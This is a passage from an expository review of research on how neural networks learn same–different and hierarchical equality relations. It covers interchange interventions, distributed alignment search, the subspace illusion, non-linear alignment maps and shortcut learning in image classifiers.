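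In Tong and Pehlevan's PSVRT images, two 5 × 5 bit patterns occupied cells of a grid. Rich networks needed far fewer training patterns than lazy ones to succeed on new patterns. Their accuracy stayed perfect as the images grew, while lazier networks got worse. The black-pixel shortcut would give about 94 percent accuracy at this size, so it cannot explain the perfect scores. The hidden weights also resembled the predicted ones. Units with large positive output weights had the same weights in every cell, and units with large negative output weights had opposite weights in some neighbouring cells. The weights in four cells cannot all be opposites of one another, and Tong and Pehlevan have no clear explanation for the arrangement the networks learned.

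The Pentomino task uses shapes made of five joined squares and counts two shapes as the same if one is a rotation of the other. Rich networks again needed fewer training shapes. Their accuracy fell somewhat in larger images, but the accuracy of lazier networks fell much faster. Çağlar Gülçehre and Yoshua Bengio, who introduced the task in 2016, found that a similar network stayed at chance unless it received extra guidance in training, which the rich networks did not need. The task has only 18 shapes, so it tests a narrow range of objects.

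The results were less consistent on CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small photographs in 100 classes. Here "same" means that two different photographs belong to the same class, and the test classes did not occur in the same–different training. The network received features from VGG-19, a convolutional network pretrained on the ImageNet photographs. Richer networks generally did better with few training classes, but the richest, with γ = 1, did worst. Tong and Pehlevan suspect that it overfitted to individual training images, but they did not test this separately. In the networks with γ = 0.1, the sign of a unit's output weight was still related to the alignment of the unit's two halves.

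CIFAR-100 is also a weaker test of equality than the other two, because the network has to recognize a shared category and VGG-19 had already learned some of CIFAR-100's categories, such as lions and tigers. The benefit of richness also depended on the choice of features, and richness made little difference with features from early or late layers of VGG-19.

### Larger vocabularies and learned vectors

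Three to five symbols are enough only when the inputs are fixed random vectors and the output is a yes/no answer. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks that learn a vector for each token and have to answer with a token. Each input contained one complete ABA or ABB sequence and the first two tokens of another, which the network had to complete by the same rule.

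The test for an abstract solution was to add the average difference between the network's internal states for ABA and ABB to its state at the third token. If the network represents the rule separately from the tokens, its answer should switch to the one the other rule requires. In transformers, the answer switched in 0 percent of cases with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, 5 percent with 100, and nearly 100 percent with 500 or more. All of these networks trained on two million distinct inputs, so the networks with small vocabularies did not lack examples. The networks with 100 tokens already solved new inputs of the trained kind, despite the switching rate of 5 percent.

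The variety of rules and inputs mattered as well as vocabulary size. With 100 tokens, increasing the number of rules from two to ten raised the switching rate from 5 to 95 percent. With 10,000 tokens but only 200 distinct inputs, the rate was near zero, and the networks memorized their training data without generalizing. The number of tokens needed also depends on the task. When the network had to find the attribute paired with a repeated name, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the rate was 23 percent with five tokens and close to its maximum with every larger vocabulary.

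Li and Webb also gave the networks a cue to rely on. In the extreme case, half of the tokens appeared only in role A during training and half only in role B, and the test reversed the roles. Networks with 100 tokens failed this test, but those with large vocabularies passed it. The switching rate nevertheless fell from 98 percent without such a cue to near zero when every token had a fixed role. The 98 percent cannot come from networks with 100 tokens, because their rate was 5 percent. The intervention may therefore miss some solutions that generalize.

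These rates also depend on how long a network has trained. Li and Webb measured them when a network first reached 95 percent accuracy, but when they trained networks with 50 or 100 tokens far beyond that point, the switching rate eventually rose sharply. At least in this task, a small vocabulary delays the abstract solution but does not rule it out. A feed-forward network without attention also reached a rate of 100 percent with 10,000 tokens, though it took about twice as many training steps as a transformer to reach top accuracy. Li and Webb did not vary richness, so their results don't show whether richer learning would reduce the number of tokens needed.

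Networks that learn their own vectors also have trouble with tokens that never occur in training. *To See the Unseen* (2026) reports that in transformers trained on propositional logic, the vectors of such tokens collapse, which hinders generalization to them. If two unseen tokens have nearly the same vector, even a good comparison step can barely tell them apart. Tong and Pehlevan's fixed random vectors avoid this problem because a new symbol is as distinct from the others as any training symbol. Most of the logic experiments used small models, but Gemma 3, a family of openly available language models, also showed some signs of collapse and was considerably slower to fine-tune with unseen tokens.

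## Locating equality variables inside a network by intervention

A feed-forward network can learn hierarchical equality almost perfectly and apply it to new random vectors, but its answers do not show whether it judges each pair separately. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, looked for the two judgements by taking parts of the network's internal state on one input and inserting them while it processed another. Their work is based on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm faithfully summarizes a more complicated system. The algorithm and the network must give the same answers not only on ordinary inputs but also when a researcher changes an intermediate value in the algorithm and makes the corresponding change in the network.

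### One interchange intervention

The hypothesized algorithm is the three-gate circuit described earlier. For an input (w, x, y, z), it computes

L = (w = x), R = (y = z), answer = (L = R).

With (A, A, B, C) as the base input, L is true and R is false, so the answer is false. With (D, E, F, F) as the source, L is false and R is true, so the answer is also false. An interchange intervention that replaces the base's value of L with the source's makes both relations false, so they match and the answer becomes true.

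To pass this test, a network has to combine the source's left relation with the base's right relation. Neither input gives "true" on its own, so the network would fail if it kept the base's answer or copied the source's.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such interventions after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm:

IIA = (interventions with matching answers) / (all interventions tested).

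If the base and the source are the same input, the intervention changes nothing and IIA equals ordinary accuracy. When the relations are balanced and independent, the chance level for moving L is 50 percent. The source's L equals the base's L half the time, and in those cases the base's original answer is still correct, so a network whose output never changes under the intervention scores 50 percent. A network that always outputs the source's answer also scores 50 percent.

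### A hand-built network that follows the algorithm

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, constructed a network for which the correspondence is known in advance. It represents each of three shapes by two arbitrary numbers, and its first hidden layer has four units for the left pair and four for the right. Geiger, Harding and Icard use a smaller version with one number per object, which is easier to calculate by hand. Its first hidden layer has the units

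ReLU(w − x), ReLU(x − w), ReLU(y − z), ReLU(z − y).

The first two add up to l = |w − x| and the last two to r = |y − z|. The rest of the network computes

o = |l − r| − 0.99(l + r),

and the answer is "false" if o is positive and "true" otherwise. If both pairs match, o is zero. If only one pair matches, o is one percent of the other pair's difference, which is positive. If neither matches, the subtracted term normally outweighs the first and o is negative. The exception is when one difference is less than about half a percent of the other.

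We can repeat the intervention above with A = 1, B = 2, C = 5, D = 3, E = 7 and F = 4.

| Run | First-layer units | l | r | o | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 1, 2, 5) | 0, 0, 0, 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.03 | false |
| Source (3, 7, 4, 4) | 0, 4, 0, 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.04 | false |
| Base with the source's first two units | 0, 4, 0, 3 | 4 | 3 | −5.93 | true |

The network's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. This match depends on an alignment, which defines what each part of the network stands for. It groups the first two units into the variable L, counts every non-zero difference as "different", and leaves out the units in the next layer. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, which gives 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and 531,441 with two. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues provide code that confirms the match for their network.

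### Why single neurons are the wrong unit

Training rarely produces such a tidy division of labour between units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues show how this can mislead a researcher with a two-unit network for logical AND. On inputs p and q, each 0 or 1, the network computes

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q, h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q,

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when both inputs are 1 and never above 1.28 otherwise, so the network is always correct.

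Suppose a researcher guesses that h₁ stores p and h₂ stores q. The base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), so copying p from the source into the base should change the answer to "true". The intervention combines the source's h₁, 0.60, with the base's h₂, 0.94. They add up to 1.54, and the answer stays "false". The guess fails even though the network has all the information about p and q.

The weights are the sine and cosine of 20 degrees, which means that the hidden layer is the input rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating it back gives

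y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = p, y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ = q.

If the researcher replaces y₁ instead of h₁ and then returns to the original coordinates, the hidden state is the one for (1, 1) and the network outputs "true". Both variables are spread over both neurons, but each has its own direction in the space of hidden states.

### Distributed alignment search

For a larger network nobody knows the right rotation beforehand. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it. The researcher chooses a layer and decides how many coordinates to reserve for each variable of the algorithm. An orthogonal matrix Q, which can rotate or reflect the hidden state h but not stretch it, gives new coordinates Qh. To move the left relation, the method computes

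h_new = Qᵀ[P Qh_source + (I − P)Qh_base].

P keeps the coordinates reserved for the left relation and sets the others to zero, and I − P does the opposite. The transpose Qᵀ undoes the rotation. The resulting h_new takes its reserved coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, and the later layers continue from it. A variable's subspace is the span of the directions reserved for it.

DAS finds Q by gradient descent on a large set of interventions. For each one, the algorithm supplies the answer that the network ought to give. The training objective is

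minimise over Q: Σ cross-entropy(network's answer after the intervention, algorithm's answer).

Cross-entropy is a penalty that grows as the network assigns less probability to the required answer. DAS changes Q but keeps the network's weights frozen, so it can only search for directions along which the existing network already responds as required, and cannot teach the network the task in the ordinary sense.

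Gradient descent also avoids searching through every possible group of neurons. There are about 600 million ways to pick 16 neurons out of 32, even before considering rotated directions. Geiger, Wu and colleagues found that DAS took 502 seconds on hierarchical equality, while testing only 32 candidate groups of neurons took 31 seconds.

### The hierarchical equality results

Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied DAS to feed-forward networks with three layers of 16 or 32 units. They had trained the networks on 1.92 million examples without building in separate judgements of the two pairs. The networks were perfectly accurate, including on vectors absent from training.

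The researchers compared three algorithms, all of which solve the task. The first computes both equality relations and then compares them. The second stores only the left relation and computes the rest in a single final step. The third stores only the identity of the first object. For each algorithm, they also tried two alignments made of whole neurons. A brute-force search tested groups of adjacent neurons, and the "localist" alignment replaced the learned rotation with a nearby assignment of whole neurons.

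The table gives IIA in percent for layers 1, 2 and 3, in that order. "Dimensions" is the number of coordinates reserved for each variable.

| Alignment | Both relations | Left relation only | Identity of first object | First object's identity within the left-relation subspace, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, 16 units, 1 dimension | 88 / 51 / 50 | 85 / 54 / 50 | 51 / 52 / 50 | 51 |
| DAS, 16 units, 2 dimensions | 97 / 54 / 50 | 85 / 55 / 50 | 50 / 52 / 51 | 50 |
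| DAS, 16 units, 8 dimensions | 100 / 57 / 50 | 90 / 56 / 50 | 52 / 53 / 51 | 51 |
| DAS, 32 units, 2 dimensions | 93 / 63 / 49 | 92 / 65 / 50 | 52 / 55 / 52 | 50 |
| DAS, 32 units, 4 dimensions | 97 / 63 / 49 | 94 / 65 / 50 | 51 / 55 / 52 | 51 |
| DAS, 32 units, 16 dimensions | 99 / 67 / 53 | 99 / 65 / 50 | 49 / 55 / 52 | 51 |
| Brute-force search | 60 / 56 / 52 | 64 / 64 / 57 | 50 / 51 / 54 | not tested |
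| Localist alignment | 73 / 56 / 48 | 60 / 50 / 49 | 46 / 47 / 48 | not tested |

IIA is highest for both relations in layer 1, at 100 percent in the smaller network and 99 percent in the larger one. The first layer therefore has two parts that a researcher can exchange separately, and the later layers use them as the left and right relations. This is good evidence that training alone can produce the two intermediate judgements.

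In layer 3, IIA is at chance. A plausible reason is that the network has already compared the two relations, and little more than the final answer is left. One cannot tell from the answer "false" which of the two pairs matches, so there would be no separate left relation to exchange.

In the smaller network, one dimension per variable gives 88 percent and eight give 100 percent. With eight, the two subspaces fill the whole layer. The hand-built network shows how a yes/no judgement can need several dimensions. It spreads "different" over several units, each of which responds to a difference in one direction, and no single direction captures all of them.

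Whole neurons do much worse than rotated directions, reaching at best 73 percent for both relations. The localist alignment beats the brute-force search, which is possible because the search tested only adjacent neurons. The brute-force figures may be unreliable, though, because the same nine numbers appear in the paper's table for a language task with a completely different network, which looks like a copying error.

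The left-relation hypothesis also scores well in layer 1, but this is consistent with the network storing both relations, since a network that does so necessarily stores the left one. The first-object hypothesis is a real alternative, and it stays close to chance. Larger subspaces don't help, so the low score doesn't seem to come from one- or two-dimensional subspaces being too small to hold an object described by several numbers.

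These scores are the best of three runs, measured on the same interventions used to fit the rotation. Each run also used the same trained network, so the table gives little evidence of how often training leads to this solution. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) later repeated the experiment with ten runs and separate test interventions, and found the same pattern with orthogonal maps, including the sharp drop in layer 3.

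Geiger, Wu and colleagues also applied DAS to untrained networks that performed at chance. It could not raise IIA in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. A very wide layer contains so many random directions that some happen to affect the output in a useful way. A high IIA in a wide network therefore means little without the IIA of an untrained network of the same size.

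### Looking for objects inside the left relation

A subspace that behaves like "same" or "different" might instead encode the two objects being compared. If the intervention copied both D and E from the source into the base, later layers could compare them and produce the predicted answer, which is the same result we would see if the subspace stored the relation itself.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested whether the subspace for the left relation held its two objects, w and x, separately. They froze the rotation that had located the subspace and trained another one inside it, reserving half of its dimensions for the identity of w, the first object. If the objects were held separately, swapping in this half from another input should make the network compare the new w with the old x. IIA was 50 or 51 percent in every setting.

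The same test gave a very different result for BERT, a language model fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences in each pair differed in a single word, such as "taxi" in one and "car" in the other. DAS found a subspace in layer 9 that seemed to encode whether one word entails the other, with an IIA of 100 percent. But a search inside this subspace found the identity of a word with an IIA of 97 to 98 percent, so the subspace stored the two words rather than the relation between them.

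Geiger, Wu and colleagues conclude that the equality relations are entirely abstracted from the objects, which is a somewhat stronger claim than the test supports. The test rules out a subspace that holds the objects in separable form, but not every trace of them. The hand-built network would also fail the identity test, because its left units hold the difference between w and x, so w can't be replaced alone. Yet its state still depends on the objects, since 3 and 7 produce a 4 while 3 and 5 produce a 2.

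### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how DAS can find a subspace that the network does not use. This happens when a layer contains both a disconnected direction and a dormant one. The value along the disconnected direction differs between "same" and "different" inputs, but no later layer responds to it. The dormant direction could change the answer, but its value is the same for all the inputs in question.

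Neither direction works alone. Moving the disconnected one has no effect on the answer, and moving the dormant one has no effect because there is no difference to move. Their sum works. Let v₁ be the disconnected direction and v₂ the dormant one, both of length 1 and at right angles, and let v = (v₁ + v₂)/√2. If the source and base differ by Δ along v₁, moving the component along v adds

(Δ/2)(v₁ + v₂)

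to the base's state. The disconnected direction supplies the difference and the dormant direction passes it on to the output.

Suppose a layer's state is (1, 0) when the left pair matches and (−1, 0) when it does not. The first number has no effect on later layers. A negative second number would make the network answer as if the left pair were mismatched, but the second number is never negative in ordinary use. If the base has a matching left pair and the source has a mismatched one, Δ is −2, so the intervention adds (−1, −1) and the new state is (0, −1). The answer flips as predicted, even though the network does not normally use this layer to tell whether the pair matches.

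Makelov and colleagues found a case of this in a language model that had to complete a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other. DAS located a single direction that seemed to encode the position of the names, in a layer that earlier research had found to contribute almost nothing to the task. The layer was the wide inner part of a feed-forward block (an MLP). The block maps this layer to a narrower output, so many directions in the layer have no effect on that output.

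The algebra suggests checking a direction by removing its disconnected part and repeating the intervention with what remains. In the example, the effect disappears, because the second number is 0 for both inputs. But a direction with a disconnected part is not necessarily spurious. A network may write the same signal to one direction that it uses and another that it doesn't. Intervening on a mixture of the two then works, and it still works after the researcher removes the unused part.

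Part of the dispute is over what counts as a representation. Makelov and colleagues point out that their construction can be described in an equivalent way. In the example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) both carry the relation and affect the output, but their effects cancel out. One could say that the layer really represents the relation twice and that the intervention reveals this by changing only one copy. Makelov and colleagues find that implausible, since nearly every MLP layer between two communicating parts of a model would then contain such a pair.

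Wu, Geiger and several colleagues disputed the illusion argument in a 2024 reply, which Sutter and colleagues cite among the counterarguments to recent critiques. Geiger also co-wrote the version of the illusion paper that appeared at a conference that year.

Makelov and colleagues do not reject DAS, and they used it in the same language task to find a direction for the position of the names. Further experiments on the parts of the model involved confirmed that the model uses this direction. They consider the residual stream less prone to the illusion than MLP layers. The equality networks are also less prone to it than a language model's MLP layers, because the weight matrices between their hidden layers are square. A square matrix usually has no direction that it ignores completely, although it may nearly ignore some.

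### States that no input produces

In the example, the network would never reach the state (0, −1) by itself. An ordinary interchange intervention avoids part of this problem, because every value it inserts comes from a real input. But the combination of inserted and remaining values can still be one that no input produces.

In the hand-built network, the combination happens to be one that can occur without an intervention. After the intervention, the first-layer units are 0, 4, 0 and 3, the same values that the input (3, 7, 2, 5) produces. That input has the source's left pair and the base's right pair. The same comparison is possible in a trained network, where a large gap between the two states would be a warning that the combination may not occur without an intervention.

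Some interventions do not use values taken from real inputs. In the hand-built network, for example, a researcher could set both of the left pair's units to 5, although an input can activate at most one of them. Geiger, Harding and Icard interpret equal activity in these units as "same", which is right for every state that an input can produce. It would be wrong here, because the network adds the two values and gets a difference of 10. With the base's right-hand units still at 0 and 3, o is −5.87, so the network answers "true", which is the correct answer when both pairs are mismatched.

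Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues do not interpret such states, since their alignment assigns a meaning to an internal state only if some input produces it. The same limit applies to experiments that add a direction to a state, as Lepori and colleagues did with their probe, instead of copying a value from another input. If the resulting state lies outside the normal range, a changed answer shows what the later layers can do, but not necessarily what they do with real images.

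### Unrestricted alignment maps

Nothing in the theory of causal abstraction requires the map between network and algorithm to be a rotation. Sutter and colleagues prove that without some such restriction the theory loses most of its content. Under five assumptions, a suitable map aligns any network with any algorithm for its task:

- The set of possible inputs is countable.
- Different inputs lead to different states in every layer.
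- In every layer, each possible answer has some state that produces it.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly speaking, if every input leaves its own distinct state, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input from the state, assign the values the algorithm would compute, and produce a state that leads the network to the required answer. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the map performs. Sutter and colleagues describe their proof as relying on an extreme form of overfitting.

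The theorem assumes that distinct inputs lead to distinct states, so it does not apply to the hand-built network. In that network's first layer, (1, 1, 2, 5) and (3, 3, 2, 5) lead to the same state because a matching pair always gives zero. More generally, a representation of sameness that discards the objects would violate the assumption, but networks that keep traces of the objects may satisfy it.

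Sutter and colleagues also tested flexible maps in practice. They trained a network with three layers of 16 units on hierarchical equality and compared three kinds of map. One selected individual neurons, another used an orthogonal matrix as in DAS, and the most flexible was a neural network in which every step can be reversed. With this non-linear map, IIA was close to perfect in all three layers, both for the two relations together and for the left relation alone. The drop in layer 3, which had seemed to show where the network compares the relations, disappeared.

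So the drop shows that the relations are no longer available in linear form, but it doesn't show that they have disappeared. This may still be informative, since the next step in the network begins with a linear operation.

With the most complex map, IIA in the first layer exceeded 80 percent even in a network with random weights, so a high IIA from a flexible map is poor evidence that the network has learned anything. As training went on, simpler maps also reached higher scores.

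For the identity of the first object, IIA stayed near 50 percent with all three maps. Sutter and colleagues' additional experiments suggest that the object's identity is present and that their non-linear map was too limited to use it. If that is right, the first-object row in the DAS table shows only that the network doesn't hold the object's identity in a linearly exchangeable form.

Sutter and colleagues found similar behaviour in Pythia, a family of language models, on the sentence-completion task with two people. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet a non-linear map also aligned the algorithm with the smaller models, and it aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's IIA rose along with the model's accuracy. They think this favours linear maps but say they cannot justify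 the intuition formally. Even with linear maps, IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task.

### Implementation, explanation and new objects

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept the theorem and place it in an older debate. Hilary Putnam and John Searle had argued that, on loose definitions, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. Many philosophers responded by requiring that the system's causes and effects also match those of the computation. Sutter and colleagues' result shows that this requirement is also too weak if the map is unrestricted.

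In reply, they distinguish implementation from explanation. They accept that a network implements an algorithm under any map that preserves the effects of interventions, because a researcher can use such a map to control the network. But an implementation need not explain much. In the second circuit described earlier, which has an idle gate for the first pair, making that pair "different" requires changing the gate and also rewriting the final step so that it reads only the last two inputs. The intervention works, but the hypothesis of two separate judgements hardly describes how that circuit reaches its answers.

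Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that a good explanation should predict what happens with new inputs. A child who solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing two relations should also solve it with up and down arrows, if the child can tell the arrows apart. Failure would suggest that the child's internal state represented sameness only within a limited domain. They cite research by Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to locate variables in language models, then used those variables to predict how the models would handle altered versions of a task, such as the same price comparison in another currency.

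The same view helps with imperfect alignments. Suppose a network treats one mismatched pair as the same and therefore gives the wrong final answer. An algorithm that included this exception would fit the network perfectly. The plain equality algorithm fits slightly worse, but it lets a researcher say that the network misrepresented that pair. Geiger, Harding and Icard think researchers can speak of misrepresentation only if they prefer a simpler, less accurate description in this way.

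They also note that Sutter and colleagues found the required maps strikingly hard to learn. This is true of the first-object algorithm, but the non-linear maps for the two relational algorithms were nearly perfect.

Testing on new examples exposes some empty alignments. In the language task, Sutter and colleagues fitted a non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another. IIA was low, so the map had depended on the particular names. But new examples of the same kind may be too easy a test, since the 80 percent score in the untrained equality network came from interventions not used to fit the map. A stricter test would fit a simple map on one kind of object, apply it unchanged to a visibly different kind, and compare the result with an untrained network. The equality networks have not been tested this way, because all their objects are random vectors.

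## Shortcuts that image networks learn in place of the relation

### A rule that works on patterns it has never met

Suppose a network has to compare two random bit patterns, and half of the pairs are identical. The total number of black pixels in an identical pair is always even, because both patterns have the same number. If each has seven, for example, the total is 14. When the two patterns differ, the total is odd almost exactly half the time.

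A classifier can therefore answer "different" when the total is odd and "same" when it is even. It gets every identical pair right and half of the different pairs, so its accuracy on a balanced set is

½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%.

This rule uses only the total for the whole image, so it never compares the patterns or needs to locate them. It also scores 75 percent on patterns that did not occur in training. A researcher who held out half of the patterns for testing would see no drop in accuracy, and might conclude that the network had learned a rough version of the relation.

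A better test would use only patterns with an even number of black pixels. The total would then always be even, so the rule would output "same" every time and its accuracy would fall to 50 percent. A network that compared the patterns would be unaffected. Breaking the regularity that the network might be using therefore matters more than using new test objects.

A network is unlikely to learn this particular rule, because it is hard to train a network by gradient descent to tell odd totals from even ones. But a set of images can contain many other regularities, and researchers seldom know in advance which ones a network will learn.

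### The failures of 2018

Early convolutional networks often failed even on images like those they were trained on. Kim and colleagues trained nine small networks, with two, four or six convolutional layers, on each of the 23 SVRT problems, using a million images per problem. Some problems concern spatial relations, such as whether two shapes touch, and others require finding identical shapes. The networks did uniformly worse on the same–different problems, and on two of them even the best network was barely above chance. One of those two involves judging whether a shape is the mirror image of another, which people learned to do from about six examples on average. Deeper networks did better on same–different problems, while network size hardly mattered for spatial ones.

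On PSVRT, Kim and colleagues varied one property of the images at a time and trained a network on 20 million images per setting, from ten random starting points. The network learned the spatial task almost immediately in every setting. On the same–different task, accuracy either jumped suddenly during training or stayed at chance. With images more than 60 pixels wide, over half of the runs stayed at chance. Larger patterns had no visible effect, although going from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 raises the number of possible patterns from 512 to more than 500 trillion.

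The networks were therefore not memorizing individual patterns. Kim and colleagues suggest that the networks learn "subtraction templates", filters with one positive and one negative region. If two identical patterns fall into the two regions, their contributions cancel. Each template fits only one relative position of the patterns, so the network needs a separate template for each relative position. Two 4 × 4 patterns have about 1,400 possible relative positions in an image 30 pixels wide and about 62,000 in one 180 pixels wide.

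Such a template would compare the two patterns, so it would not strictly be a shortcut. It would work for any new pattern and fail only at a new relative position. The idea fits the learning curves, but Kim and colleagues present it as a working hypothesis and do not report examining the filters.

In their test, the relation network learned a narrower solution, which worked only on the objects it was trained on. This design, by Santoro and colleagues, runs the image features from each pair of locations through the same small network and adds up the results. The objects were squares and circles in six colours, and each version of the training set left out a different one of the 12 combinations. A network might see cyan circles and green squares, for example, but never a cyan square. Averaged over all 12 versions, accuracy rose to about 90 percent on the training objects but stayed at chance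 on images with the missing object. With only 11 training objects, the result doesn't show what the network would learn from a more varied set.

Kim and colleagues then removed the need to find the objects. They put each pattern in its own image, ran both images through copies of one convolutional network, and passed the joined outputs to a classifier. This Siamese network learned the task within five million images at every image size. They concluded that the hard part is separating the objects, and proposed that brains do this through feedback processes such as attention and working memory. The experiment supports the conclusion better than the proposal about brains, because the researchers separated the objects themselves. Like their other PSVRT experiments, it had no separate test set.

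### Later successes on the same images

*Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* reports that ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, reached high accuracy on all 23 SVRT problems with only 28,000 training images. The network has skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the next few layers. With 1,000 images, it did worse on same–different problems than on spatial ones. The paper does not treat this gap as a difference between the network and people, who come to the task with a lifetime of visual experience. It also notes that any network with feedback that runs for a fixed number of steps can be rewritten as a feed-forward network, which makes it hard to show that feedback is necessary.

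Networks can also achieve this kind of success without pretraining. Messina, Amato and colleagues (2021), in *Solving the same-different task with convolutional neural networks*, trained networks from scratch on four of the hardest problems, with 400,000 images for each. On Problem 1, which uses two closed curves, an 18-layer ResNet scored 99.2 percent, and 98.9 percent without its skip connections. CorNet-S, a network with feedback loops modelled on the primate visual system, scored 96.9 percent, and still scored 94.2 percent when the loops were replaced with additional layers. Skip connections and loops could matter more in tests on which the networks had no further training.

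Two older networks, AlexNet and VGG-19, mostly stayed at 50 percent accuracy. But AlexNet reached 80.1 percent on Problem 1 when Messina and colleagues normalized the input images, and VGG-19 reached 93.8 percent with normalization between its layers, though only in one of two configurations. Some of the early failures may therefore be due more to the choice of network and training settings than to a general limit.

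*Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* reports a different ranking of the networks. AlexNet learned a same–different task to above-chance accuracy, while ResNet-50 stayed close to chance even after long training with all its weights free to change. The paper suggests that AlexNet's fully connected layers might help it relate distant parts of an image. That explanation fits poorly with the results of Messina and colleagues, and because the findings conflict, it is risky to attribute success or failure to one architectural feature. AlexNet also did badly on the paper's generalization tests, so it had probably learned a rule tied to the training images.

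### Nine other kinds of shape

The high SVRT scores came from tests on further SVRT images. Puebla and Bowers (2022), in *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, trained ResNets on the closed curves of SVRT Problem 1 and tested them on nine other kinds of shape. *MindSet* (2024), a collection of psychological tests for neural networks, includes all ten sets. Each image shows two shapes that do not overlap, and most sets draw them as plain outlines.

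The networks did better on new shapes that closely resembled the old ones. According to *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory* (2023), they tended to be right on the Irregular and Regular sets, which look much like the training images, and wrong on less similar sets such as Lines and Arrows. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, found the same broad pattern with a similar ResNet-50. On their own images, it scored 84.8 percent on new closed curves but only 57 to 63 percent on handwritten characters, textured shapes and photographs of objects.

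A network could fail on the Lines and Arrows sets for reasons other than an inability to compare shapes. Every object in the Lines set is a scaled or flipped version of one shape, and the "different" pairs are mirror images. A network that treats mirror images as the same would fail on these pairs even if it compared the shapes well. The objects in the Arrows set consist of identical lines and triangles and differ only in how these parts are arranged, so a network might represent two different arrows as alike before it compares them.

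The drop in accuracy with thicker outlines, which Quanta Magazine reports, does not have this problem, because the shapes stay the same. It is better evidence that the networks used something specific to the training images, but it does not identify what they used or show that convolutional networks cannot learn the relation. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) argues that they can learn it through meta-learning, which means training across many small tasks.

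### Colour, texture and shape

When objects have several properties, a network may compare only one property. Tartaglini and colleagues used objects that varied in colour, texture and shape. Objects in a "same" pair matched in all three and objects in a "different" pair differed in all three, so a network could get a perfect score by comparing any one.

Tartaglini and colleagues tested which properties the networks compared by using pairs that matched in some properties but not others. The table shows the percentage of pairs that vision transformers called "same". One was trained from scratch. The others started from CLIP, a network pretrained to match 400 million images with their captions, and were then trained on coloured shapes, grayscale versions that kept the texture, or plain grey silhouettes.

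| What the two objects share | From scratch, coloured shapes | CLIP, coloured shapes | CLIP, grayscale shapes | CLIP, grey silhouettes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shape | 15 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Texture | 17 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Colour | 86 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Texture and shape | 16 | 9 | 6 | 24 |
| Colour and shape | 87 | 41 | 26 | 47 |
| Colour and texture | 96 | 89 | 59 | 2 |
| All three | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

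The network trained from scratch judged pairs mostly by colour. It answered "same" for 86 percent of pairs that matched only in colour and for 16 percent of pairs that matched in everything but colour. Its accuracy fell from 92.9 percent on coloured shapes to 66.2 percent on grayscale shapes and 62.6 percent on silhouettes.

CLIP pretraining made the network much more sensitive to the other properties. After training on coloured shapes, it rarely accepted a match in colour alone or texture alone, but it accepted 89 percent of pairs that shared both. It seems to have measured overall similarity, with colour and texture together outweighing shape, rather than checking one property. After training on silhouettes, the network rejected nearly all pairs that differed only in shape, because shape was the only property it could have used in training. But it did not simply compare shapes, since it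 also rejected 96 percent of pairs that shared only their shape.

All three CLIP networks were nearly perfect on ordinary test pairs, so their accuracy did not reveal these differences. The unexpected answers were not all clearly errors, because the training images contained no partial matches and so did not show how to classify, for example, a red square next to a red circle with the same texture. The networks did compare the objects, but by a looser standard than the researchers intended.

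The effect of pretraining also depended on the architecture. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch showed no preference for colour or texture. One pretrained with CLIP and fine-tuned on coloured shapes showed a slight preference, and was 7.3 percentage points less accurate on silhouettes than on coloured shapes.

People seem to have the opposite preference. In a conference abstract, *Learning Same-Different Relations of Visual Properties*, Kellman, Baker and colleagues (2025) gave people and a network pairs in which only two of three properties (shape, colour and texture) were relevant. After 256 training trials, people did better when shape was relevant than when it was not. The network learned best when shape was irrelevant.

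They then tested people and the network on new colours, textures and shapes. People were about 80 percent correct, slightly above their level at the end of training. The network reached 62 percent when colour and texture counted, and never more than 55 percent otherwise. The Siamese network combined two copies of AlexNet pretrained on ImageNet, so it did not have to separate the objects itself. Presenting the objects separately had removed the main obstacle in Kim and colleagues' experiments, but here the network still did not learn a rule that carried over to new values of the same properties.

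### Objects rotated in depth

Giving the network each picture separately was no more successful on a harder kind of sameness. In the classic mental-rotation task, the viewer sees two pictures of objects built from cubes, shown from different angles, and decides whether they are the same object or mirror images. Khazoum, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) trained Siamese networks on this task in *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments*, using three sizes of ResNet and two vision transformers as the shared part.

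All of them scored close to 100 percent on the training objects, even from angles not seen in training, but fell to chance on new objects. Their success from new angles shows that they had not just memorized the training images. Most likely, they had learned what each training object looks like from different sides, which did not help them with other objects.

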